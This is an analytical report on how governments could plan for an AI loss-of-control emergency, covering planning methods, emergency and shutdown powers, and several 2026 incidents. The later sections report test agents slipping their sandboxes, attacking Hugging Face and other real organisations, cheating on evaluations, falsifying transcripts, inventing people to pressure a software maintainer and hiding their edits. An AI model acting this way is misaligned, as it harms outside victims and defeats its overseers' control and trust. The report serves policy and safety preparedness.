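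US defence planners developed capabilities-based planning in the early 2000s to decide what their forces must be able to do without first predicting the next war. The Department of Homeland Security began borrowing the approach in 2004 as it set a national preparedness goal. Caudle's *Homeland Security Capabilities-Based Planning* compares that process with defence practice. Planners write a varied set of scenarios, list the tasks each would involve, and work out what responders need for those tasks. For example, an earthquake would require searches of collapsed buildings, so planners work out how many trained teams must be able to arrive within a set time. Dutch flood planners and American bank regulators use related methods.

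All-hazards planning and capabilities planning can lead to different preparations for the model that copied itself to rented computers. An all-hazards planner has no consequences to prepare for while the copies harm nobody. A capabilities planner would look for ways to find and stop the copies, but only if the planning scenarios included an escape.

### Fifteen American scenarios

The US government based its list of target capabilities on 15 National Planning Scenarios. Twelve were about terrorism, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, and the others covered natural disasters and pandemic influenza. The White House's Homeland Security Council nevertheless called them "all-hazards planning scenarios" in a summary reprinted by OODA Loop. The scenarios guided planning at all levels of government, according to Government Technology.

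If planners rank each capability by the share of scenarios in this set that call for it, one that helps only against terrorists can score up to 80%. A capability that helps only in the other emergencies can score at most 20%, however often hurricanes occur, and one that helps only against an escaped AI system scores zero. Officials could correct this by giving some scenarios more weight, but they would then have to judge how likely each one is, which the method is meant to avoid.

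Mengesha and colleagues also complain that the scenarios, written in the mid-2000s, still shaped the list long after the threats had changed.

*Building a Contingency Menu*, an article on American homeland security, recommends planning "based on neither threats nor scenarios exclusively", because terrorists adapt and rely on surprise. A misaligned AI system that works around each attempt to contain it would be a similar opponent. But planners can't easily abandon scenarios, because they need some event in mind to notice that a capability is missing.

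### The influenza plan and Covid-19

Pandemic influenza ranked highest in Britain's risk assessments from 2005 until just before Covid-19. In 2018, officials briefing a new health secretary put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the previous century. The Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concludes that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

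The 2019 assessment had two scenarios for infectious disease in people. In one, influenza made half the population ill and killed 820,000. In the other, a new disease modelled on the 2002–03 SARS outbreak made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK by June 2023, so its scale was much closer to that of the influenza scenario.

The influenza plan failed mainly because of officials' assumptions about the response. Hallett found that they had planned to cope with mass illness rather than stop the disease spreading. They expected basic contact tracing to control the SARS-like disease, which was reasonable for 2,000 cases. Neither scenario required a system that could test, trace and isolate people on the scale of a pandemic, and Britain did not have one.

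Mengesha and colleagues' explanation is instead that planners did not expect people without symptoms to spread the virus. This is less convincing because the Inquiry's own table of past outbreaks records widespread infection without symptoms in several influenza pandemics too. Large-scale contact tracing would have been worth having for either disease.

This seems to favour general capabilities over a plan for one scenario, but the officials responsible thought they already had such capabilities. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The British system used risk assessment to identify capabilities and then relied on adapting them quickly. She also said that her unit lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. This defence is weak because a government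 can only adapt capabilities it has, and two scenarios had been too few to reveal the missing capability.

Hallett recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk and connect them to what the country can do. Planners should work forwards from a risk to the capabilities it requires, and backwards from existing capabilities to how bad the risk would be. For AI, the reasonable worst case would be much less severe if officials could find and shut down an escaped model within hours. Hallett agreed with two expert witnesses that nobody could expect full preparation for an unknown disease on this scale.

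Hallett recommended abolishing the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole system of government, which complicates the usual advice to choose a lead department for AI. The UK government has kept the model but strengthened the Cabinet Office's role in such emergencies. A lead department might therefore be suitable if an AI system escaped onto a few rented computers, but the centre of government would need to lead the response to one that disabled hospitals and ports.

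### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tried out capabilities-based planning for AI on four classes of threat: loss of control, dangerous concentrations of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. To avoid a lopsided set like the American one, they varied the scenarios within each class by three either-or factors. For loss of control, these were whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible or intangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself repeatedly. This gave eight combinations per class, with one scenario for each. Where several scenarios fitted a combination, the team chose the more severe.

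The team defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model or cutting off computing power. They listed 65 capabilities and used five questions to rate 13 against the scenarios. The last column of this table illustrates how a rater might answer for one capability, cutting off the rented computers in the copied-model case. These answers do not come from the pilot.

| Criterion | Question | Possible answers | Cutting off the rented computers |
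|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no | Yes |
| Deployable | Could a competent government do it in time without specific preparation? | Yes or no | No, if the foreign host refuses |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no | Yes, if nothing else could stop the copies |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | Three levels, from negligible to major | Major, if responders know of every copy |
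| Externalities | How much harm would the measure itself do? | Three levels, from low to severe | Low for one account, higher for a whole data centre |

Mengesha and colleagues' main result is that responding to the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, whereas responding to the biological scenarios required few. They conclude that a single gap could make the whole response fail, so a government with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing".

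If a response needs 12 capabilities and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all 12 work is 0.9¹², or about 28%. At 99% each, it is about 89%. Real failures are rarely independent, and a response that partly fails may still limit the damage. But improving one capability at a time could help little until nearly all of them are reliable.

Existing institutions also covered loss of control poorly. The team measured the gap between the capabilities that scenarios required and those a government could improvise: 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentrations of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. Health agencies and cyber security centres already do some of the work that biological and cyber threats require.

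The ranking of capabilities also supports the general approach. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules a government might use to set priorities, including a "no-regret" rule. A government could start on both before settling how likely loss of control is. They ranked lower under a rule that counted only measures able to change the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions could do that in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems in use. Coordination is useful in almost every scenario, but in most it would not be enough to stop the AI.

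Nine of the 13 capabilities were useful in global catastrophes that did not threaten human existence. The other four were needed only in the existential scenarios, and all were forms of containment, aimed at computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. None of the four was needed in any of the biological scenarios.

The numbers are illustrative, and Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the ranking as tentative. They rated the capabilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each, and ran out of time to cover the other 52. They also tried using language models as raters, but say those ratings first need checking against expert judgement. The design implies 32 scenarios, but the paper gives totals of 28 and 29. Scenarios differed as much within a class as between classes, so 12 out of 13 describes an extreme loss of control rather than a typical one.

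The choice of capabilities could also have influenced the result. Four of the 13 were ways of containing AI, which loss of control is especially likely to require. A list with more capabilities related to hospitals and vaccines might have made the biological scenarios look harder. The list of events has the same problem, with its 12 terrorism scenarios. A larger panel rating all 65 capabilities would show whether the gap is real.

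### What Britain tests

Mengesha and colleagues would extend Britain's National Capabilities Assessment to AI. The assessment is an internal review of how ready the government is for its reasonable worst-case scenarios. The 2026 round included sessions on all 23 of the government's response capabilities and, for the first time, red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for weaknesses in a plan. Hallett had recommended red-teaming, partly because of what BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* describes as groupthink among scientific advisers. She wanted the challenge to come from outside the civil service, but the government says it set up the red-teaming function itself, with support from the Government Office for Science.

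Nothing published shows that the assessment tested a loss of control over AI. The assessment uses worst-case scenarios from the government's planning assumptions. The public risk register also sets out such scenarios, but has none for an escaped AI system. The government says it is acting on "systemic findings" but has not published them. A companion review of local emergency services has covered subjects from animal disease to telecoms and cyber attacks, but its published list does not include AI.

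The government has imagined loss of control in another document. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, describes five possible futures, and AI systems escape control in two of them:

- In "Open Frontier", progress slows but powerful models that anyone can download spread widely. Operators sometimes lose control of their systems, which gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages.
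- In "Take-Off", the leading system hides its aims while it controls critical systems. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy its weights to an outside server.

These futures are detailed enough to start a planning exercise, but they do not test the government's response. The Government Office for Science left out any UK government action so that departments could try their own policies against them. It suggests contingency planning as one use. In its one worked example, the health department chose three futures and left out "Open Frontier", the one with the outages. The department did include "Take-Off", but turned the question of security into whether governance could manage risk without making the country less competitive. That may have suited a study of health policy, but it would not tell a hospital what to do if its AI system resisted shutdown.

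Officials could combine the two projects with little effort by asking the teams responsible for the 23 capabilities what each would do in the first two days of an "Open Frontier" outage, and recording where nobody had an answer. Mengesha and colleagues found that each of their scenarios could occur in at least two of the government's five futures, though this was a first attempt at matching them. The government is also reviewing the method behind its national risk assessment, including whether to use several scenarios for each risk, and plans to start applying the lessons in 2027.

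### What carries over to an escaped model

The claim that general readiness is enough is partly right. Here is how some common capabilities would help with the copied model, first while it was quiet and then if it began to disrupt services:

| Capability | While the copies are quiet | If they disrupt hospitals or power |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination between departments | Useful, once someone calls a meeting | Essential, as in other emergencies |
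| Public communication | Little to tell people yet | Useful, if the channels still work |
| Backup power | No use | Keeps hospitals running |
| Cutting off computing power | Could end the incident | Needed, but harder if copies have spread |
| Identifying copies of the model | Needed to know where to act | Needed before restoring services safely |

The first three carry over from other emergencies, with some adjustment. A crisis committee used to floods would need to add cloud companies and foreign cyber agencies to its contact list. It would also need a way to communicate if the AI had compromised telephone and data networks, as in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. Backup power can work against responders, because data centres often have generators too, and cutting the mains supply to a building might not stop copies of the AI running inside.

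The last two do not carry over. Emergency planners mostly practise keeping services running or restoring them, whereas stopping the copies means deliberately switching off somebody's computers. That requires legal authority, a contact at the hosting company and engineers who can isolate the right machines without shutting down the whole site. Police and power companies have some of these capabilities, but preparing for a flood would not bring them together.

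Identifying copies is even more specialised. A cloud company could search for files that match the developer's original, but a compressed or slightly retrained copy would not match. Encryption might also prevent the company from reading its customers' files. Responders would need the developer's engineers, agreed methods of recognising a model and permission to search files. Stockpiles and crisis committees would not help them identify copies.

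General readiness therefore does more to help the people harmed by a loss of control than to stop the system harming them. Britain's influenza planning had a similar imbalance. This may not matter in smaller incidents, because a company can stop its own agent while the emergency services deal with any damage. It matters much more if copies of the system keep running, since hospitals cannot rely on generators indefinitely.

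### A short AI annex

A short AI annex to a general emergency plan could cover the missing tasks without repeating the rest of the plan. The United States has organised its planning this way before. The *Target Capabilities List* (2008), in its entry on sharing intelligence, refers to 14 general support functions, such as transport and firefighting, and to separate annexes for biological incidents, cyber incidents and terrorism. Each annex covers what is specific to that type of incident.

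An AI annex of a few pages could state:

- who decides that an incident has begun, and on what evidence
- who leads at first, and when the centre of government takes over
- how to reach the main developers and cloud companies at any hour
- which laws allow officials to order a shutdown, and where those laws stop
- who judges whether a suspected copy is genuine, and whether any remain.

Several of the answers would be "nobody" or "no such law", and the annex should record those answers. It would also need to cover more than one kind of incident.

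Supporters of general capabilities could accept such an annex because it is cheap and leaves the main plan alone. Advocates of a dedicated plan might find it too thin, with some reason, since writing down an engineer's task does not train the engineer to do it. Mengesha and colleagues' results suggest that any extra money should go first to naming leaders and building contacts with companies and allies, which would cost little and help in nearly every crisis studied. The four forms of containment would probably cost much more and helped mainly in the worst cases, so a government would have to take those cases seriously before funding containment.

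## The case that planning invites secrecy and emergency powers

Some critics worry more about the powers a plan would encourage governments to use than about whether it would work. A document that describes an AI system as a threat to the nation could help officials justify secret orders, searches of private computers and the closure of lawful businesses. These critics can point to the letter the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic late on Friday 12 June 2026. Within hours, the company had taken its two most powerful models offline around the world.

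### How a problem becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory behind this worry in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They belong to the Copenhagen School, which, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), challenges the idea that security is objectively given.

In their account, securitization happens in stages. Someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state, and then asks for urgent measures that the normal rules would not allow. If the audience, perhaps a parliament or the voters, accepts the argument, the government can do things that people would otherwise resist. An argument that the audience rejects is only an attempt, or "securitizing move". *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* describes a second route, in which officials simply start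 handling an issue as a threat.

The early stages are easy to find in the British debate about loss of control, where the speakers include the head of MI5 and the Prime Minister. They want to protect the public and national security, and some researchers would add humanity itself. According to *Existential security* (Hobson, 2023), Copenhagen School writers have recently explored cases on that scale. A threat to everyone makes exceptional measures easier to justify, since almost any harm they cause looks small beside extinction. But British ministers have so far asked Parliament for ordinary measures, such as stronger cyber security law, rather than exceptional ones.

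*Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum post, uses the theory to criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the US government to treat advanced AI as a national security project. The post argues that he is too pessimistic about international cooperation and too confident that the project would not lead to nuclear war.

Securitization theory explains how a threat gains acceptance, but it doesn't show whether the threat is real. Alarming speeches also don't always lead to emergency powers. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* describes the attempt to securitize climate change, which reached the UN Security Council, as a partial success and an ultimate failure. It quotes Buzan and colleagues' definition of securitization as a move that takes politics "beyond the established rules of the game". A plan that a legislature has debated and passed is part of those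 rules, so the theory counts more heavily against secret plans than against public ones.

### Powers a plan might call on

Governments already have emergency laws that a plan could use, although legislators wrote them for wars, disasters and shortages.

| Law | What activates it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (US, 1976) | A declaration by the president | The president must renew it every year; Congress can vote to end it, but the president can veto that |
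| Communications Act, section 706 (US) | For wired networks, a proclaimed war or threat of war; for radio, any national emergency | Powers over wired networks end within six months of the war or threat |
| Defense Production Act (US, 1950) | A need related to national defence | Most powers lapse unless Congress renews them |
| Civil Contingencies Act, part 2 (UK, 2004) | A threat of serious damage, an urgent need and a gap in existing law | Regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner without Parliament's approval; courts can review them |

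The president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, but any power to shut something down must come from another law. A declaration lets him use powers in more than 100 other laws, and he must name the ones he is using. One of these laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, allows him to block payments and freeze property when a threat comes largely from abroad. He might use it against a foreign company that hosts copies of an escaped model, though the company could argue that a model built in California is not a foreign threat.

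Section 706 comes closest to an off switch. It lets the president close facilities for wire communication, which plausibly include a data centre's internet connections. It is much less clear whether it covers the computers themselves, and a model can keep running after it loses its connection.

The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of others. The act is a weak basis for a shutdown, but it might oblige a cloud company to assign engineers to search for copies of the AI. The Biden administration used it to collect safety test results from AI developers, until President Trump revoked the policy.

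British ministers have a broader power under the Civil Contingencies Act, which the government is reviewing. They can make emergency regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. Even without AI-specific powers, they could order a British data centre to switch off if an AI system threatened serious disruption to energy, communications or health services. But ministers did not use this power even for Covid-19, relying instead on public health law. They would also struggle to justify using it during the first weekend of the rented-computer case, when the copies have damaged nothing.

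### The order that took two models offline

In June the Commerce Department most likely relied on export controls instead, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). These controls treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the department can impose a licence requirement by private letter without first consulting the public. The department wrote to Anthropic, telling it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

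David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and get help with a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Outsiders could not judge these claims. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis.

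Many people suspected a political motive for the export order, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. A judge ruled in August that this label was "unlawful retaliation", Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The ruling did not concern the export order, but it shows that it is reasonable to fear that officials will punish a company they dislike.

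The worry behind the June order was that people would misuse the models to attack computers. A government could still use the same letter against a model that had begun to evade its developer but remained on the developer's servers.

### The harms critics fear

Surveillance is hard to avoid in any serious search for an escaped model. Cloud companies would have to look through customers' files or monitor what their machines computed, and the monitoring system could stay in place after the emergency. Some opponents object to much of this on principle. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacks a bill that it says envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing.

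Military control could also make a response harder. A week before the June order, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security said that no company should be able to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers if a supplier decides to withdraw its system. But if a developer discovered that a model in military use was deceiving its operators, the developer would need the government's permission to switch it off, and officials might not want to lose it.

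The June order also damaged trust abroad. Allied governments were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when it became unavailable, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". The damage matters because, in a loss-of-control emergency, Washington would need those same governments to shut down copies of the AI on their territory.

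Leading companies might also benefit from new powers. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Large companies can more easily meet rules that require expensive testing, and an emergency committee is likely to take advice from companies it already knows. But influence doesn't guarantee protection, since the government used its power against one of the leading companies in the June order.

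False alarms are a statistical problem as well as a political one. Suppose officials receive 1,000 reports of escaped models a year and one is real. A test that catches 95% of real escapes and wrongly flags 2% of the other reports would produce about 21 alarms, about 20 of them false. If officials acted only when a second, independent test with the same accuracy also flagged the report, about 69% of the remaining alarms would be real, but the chance of missing a real escape would rise from 5% to almost 10%. In practice the two tests would probably share some weaknesses, so the improvement would be smaller.

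A needless shutdown can also weaken defences. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration in June among cyber security firms, which were starting to use such models to find and fix software flaws.

### Three proposals for a shutdown power

By the end of November, three proposals would have given American authorities a clearer power to stop a model.

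California published the first of these on 18 November, in recommendations from a state agency that had consulted outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop independently verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

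Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) rejects a general pause and proposes five principles for legislation, including compulsory testing. Under his framework, the government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the model posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide which AI models reach the market* (2026) objects that Amodei does not define this phrase, and calls the framework anticompetitive.

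The third is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and Politico published on 16 October. It is much narrower than Amodei's outline. The bill would let the government act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, as CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model "evading its developer's controls", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

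| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | "An emergency"; the governor's summary gives no threshold | The state | The summary mentions no appeal against a shutdown order |
| Amodei's outline | "Unacceptable risk to the public" | The government, after testing | A "well-defined administrative process" |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk above set levels of damage or casualties | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A judge decides before the government can act |

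The bill has the strongest protection against abuse but is the least suited to an emergency. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the judge would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The bill would also prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which would rule out California's proposal. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws. Amodei's later outline would leave states free to go further in most areas, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

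In the rented-computer case, the escape would qualify as one of the bill's three causes, but the Commerce Department would still have to prove an imminent billion-dollar risk from copies that had done nothing yet. California could act at once if it decided the escape was an emergency. Either way, the order would go to a developer that had already lost control of the copies. These powers would be most useful earlier, against a company that could still stop a dangerous model but refused to.

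### What past emergency powers have done

Nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared them around the world. In *Emergencies* (2022), they studied natural disasters, accounting for the severity of each. More people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. They had not expected the higher death tolls, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power.

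This is a reason to be wary of loose triggers for emergency powers, but only indirect evidence about contingency plans. The results are correlations, and countries that give their leaders sweeping powers may handle disasters badly for other reasons. A contingency plan also doesn't have to give anyone new powers.

National emergencies in the United States can last for decades. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors kept renewing it. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution.

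The United States has also prepared emergency measures in secret. Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have kept presidential emergency action documents, which are draft orders and proclamations ready for a president to sign after a disaster such as a nuclear attack. The documents are classified, but other government records show that early versions covered censorship and the detention of people considered dangerous. Records that the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, obtained from George W. Bush's presidential library indicate that officials were working on at least one document to implement section 706. There is no public evidence that a president has used these documents to shut down a network. Still, the documents show that planning does not by itself keep a government within limits the public would accept.

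### Safeguards for a plan

Supporters of planning reply that a government without a plan will use whatever power is available, which may be broader than the one a plan would have provided. The June order supports their argument. Officials wanted to deal with a fault in one model's safeguards, but the law they apparently chose was built around nationality, so the order led to a worldwide shutdown. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set proper standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Just Security's legal analysis warns that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but to issue more private, one-off orders.

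A written plan would not have stopped an official determined to punish a company. It could have made the misuse easier to prove, but only if the plan had been public and a court could have enforced its limits. The two sides can therefore agree on several safeguards, even if they disagree about how likely loss of control is.

- A narrow trigger would name observable events, such as two independent teams confirming that a model is running outside its developer's control. Officials could then act before any damage, without a phrase as elastic as "unacceptable risk".
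- A short time limit would make an order lapse unless somebody renewed it. The Civil Contingencies Act already works this way.
- Court review could come soon after the order instead of before it. American federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, and an order of that kind normally expires within 14 days.
- Publication would cover the powers, the lead agency and the trigger in advance, and the reasons for an order soon after it. The government could keep back details that would help an attacker or the AI system.

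These safeguards would have drawbacks. A fixed trigger might miss an unusual incident, and a model with internet access could read a published plan. The time limit is likely to cause the most trouble, because nobody can reliably confirm that every copy of a model is gone. Ministers would be tempted to renew the restrictions indefinitely, as American presidents have done with other emergencies. A legislature could require new evidence and a fresh vote for each renewal, so that the restrictions would end if the government could not justify them.

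## How much evidence there already is for loss of control

By December 2026, AI agents being tested had broken into the computers of several real organisations. Nobody had intended this, and in most cases nobody noticed for days or months. People could still switch the agents off, so the incidents don't meet the strictest definitions of loss of control. But they weaken the case for waiting to plan, which would be stronger if nothing relevant had happened yet.

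### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. The company meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI later established that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and took credentials, source code and some private data.

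The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Most had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but believed the scoring system would also check how they had got it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to their search for solutions online. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were obtained. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for the group. Others refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical".

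OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the same kind of test but advised that the test could continue. Repairs after an outage on 4 July happened to wipe the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. An alert about activity in OpenAI's own network finally exposed them 11 days later, on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July.

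By then the attack was over. Activity had fallen after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face's security team and the company's own AI agents detected and stopped the activity on its servers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

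OpenAI's account of the response mentions a security firm, outside researchers and the affected companies, but no government agency. CyberScoop reported that five US senators called the Trump administration too passive. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), says the victim had to rely on a Chinese model for its investigation because American models' refusals hindered the work. A government could cheaply prevent this problem by arranging access to suitable models in advance.

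METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, though they describe these tools as often unreliable. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes.

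### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. In August the company found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. The tests' instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In the case that most concerns Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

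In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. Researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now describes two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no coordination between agents, no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

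Britain's AI Security Institute had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

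The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the agents did not have to escape. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. The institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The measured rate of such behaviour varies widely between the incidents. The institute found it in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, while Anthropic's first search found it in six of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Neither figure is a good guide to how common it is in ordinary use. The institute's task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed.

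### Which definitions the incidents meet

| Incident | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Somani and colleagues | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | No: OpenAI could end the runs | Arguable: oversight failed, but the potential for catastrophe is unclear | Deviation: no reported damage near $1.4 billion |
| Claude models break into real organisations | No: the runs ended within about 34 hours of work | Doubtful: oversight failed, but the harm was limited | Deviation |
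| Agents target real people in the AI Security Institute's test | No: staff ended the runs within an hour of the alert | Doubtful: human reviewers stopped the worst attempt | Deviation |

The Hugging Face attack comes closest to loss of control. For 11 days, agents worked online without the knowledge of anyone who could stop them, so they were arguably outside anyone's control. But regaining control was neither extremely costly nor impossible, since OpenAI only had to end its own runs. It later put its largest planned training run on hold, but did so as a precaution. Under Somani and colleagues' definition, whether the attack counts as loss of control depends on what else the agents might have done. They had administrator-level access to parts of two companies' systems, but used much of it to study a test.

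All the incidents would count as loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, whose definition includes systems that operate beyond their intended scope. None meets the Institute for Security and Technology's much narrower definition, which requires that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcome.

These models apparently stayed on computers their operators could switch off, which is the main difference from the rented-computer case. Anthropic reported in July that no Claude model had copied itself out, and OpenAI does not describe any of its models doing so. But even on its own machines, OpenAI had trouble finding everything it needed to shut down. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models responsible, but on 29 July the company found and shut down another version.

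### A warning or a contained failure

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, agrees in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence) and fears it might be the last warning shot people get, though this is her personal view. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) argues that the attack "shattered the premise" that existing safety practices are sufficient.

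Others see a test that went wrong and was fixed by ordinary security work. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that thousands of recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI", and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. The British minister Kanishka Narayan's confidence in existing security practices fits this reading. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the AI Security Institute's case "genie behavior", a term that suits agents that pursue their assigned task by means nobody wanted.

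OpenAI's later tests support the sceptics. Its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

The sceptics are probably right that better precautions would have prevented most of the harm, but they overrate the response. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on these tests, and Anthropic's January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. The delays in noticing matter to emergency planners whether or not the models were misaligned, because a plan cannot start until somebody raises the alarm.

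### Capabilities and warning signs since February

In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models were not yet capable of reliable autonomous replication. In incidents disclosed since then, agents have managed some of the steps. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account, failed to get the money for one and eventually registered another way. OpenAI's agents found working credentials and used other people's computers to launch attacks. But no reported incident combined these abilities with a model copying its own weights, so the Safety Report's judgement may still hold, though models seem closer to autonomous replication.

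The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in the same month that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist". It also said that all seven of its proposed indicators had already appeared in experiments, research or deployed systems. Several of them appeared again in the summer:

| Indicator | Evidence from the summer's incidents |
|---|---|
| Scheming: covertly pursuing misaligned goals while seeming aligned | Partial: OpenAI's agents studied how to falsify their own records |
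| Manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI to get round human control | Yes: pressure on a software maintainer; the message board |
| Deception | Yes: invented identities and edited posts |
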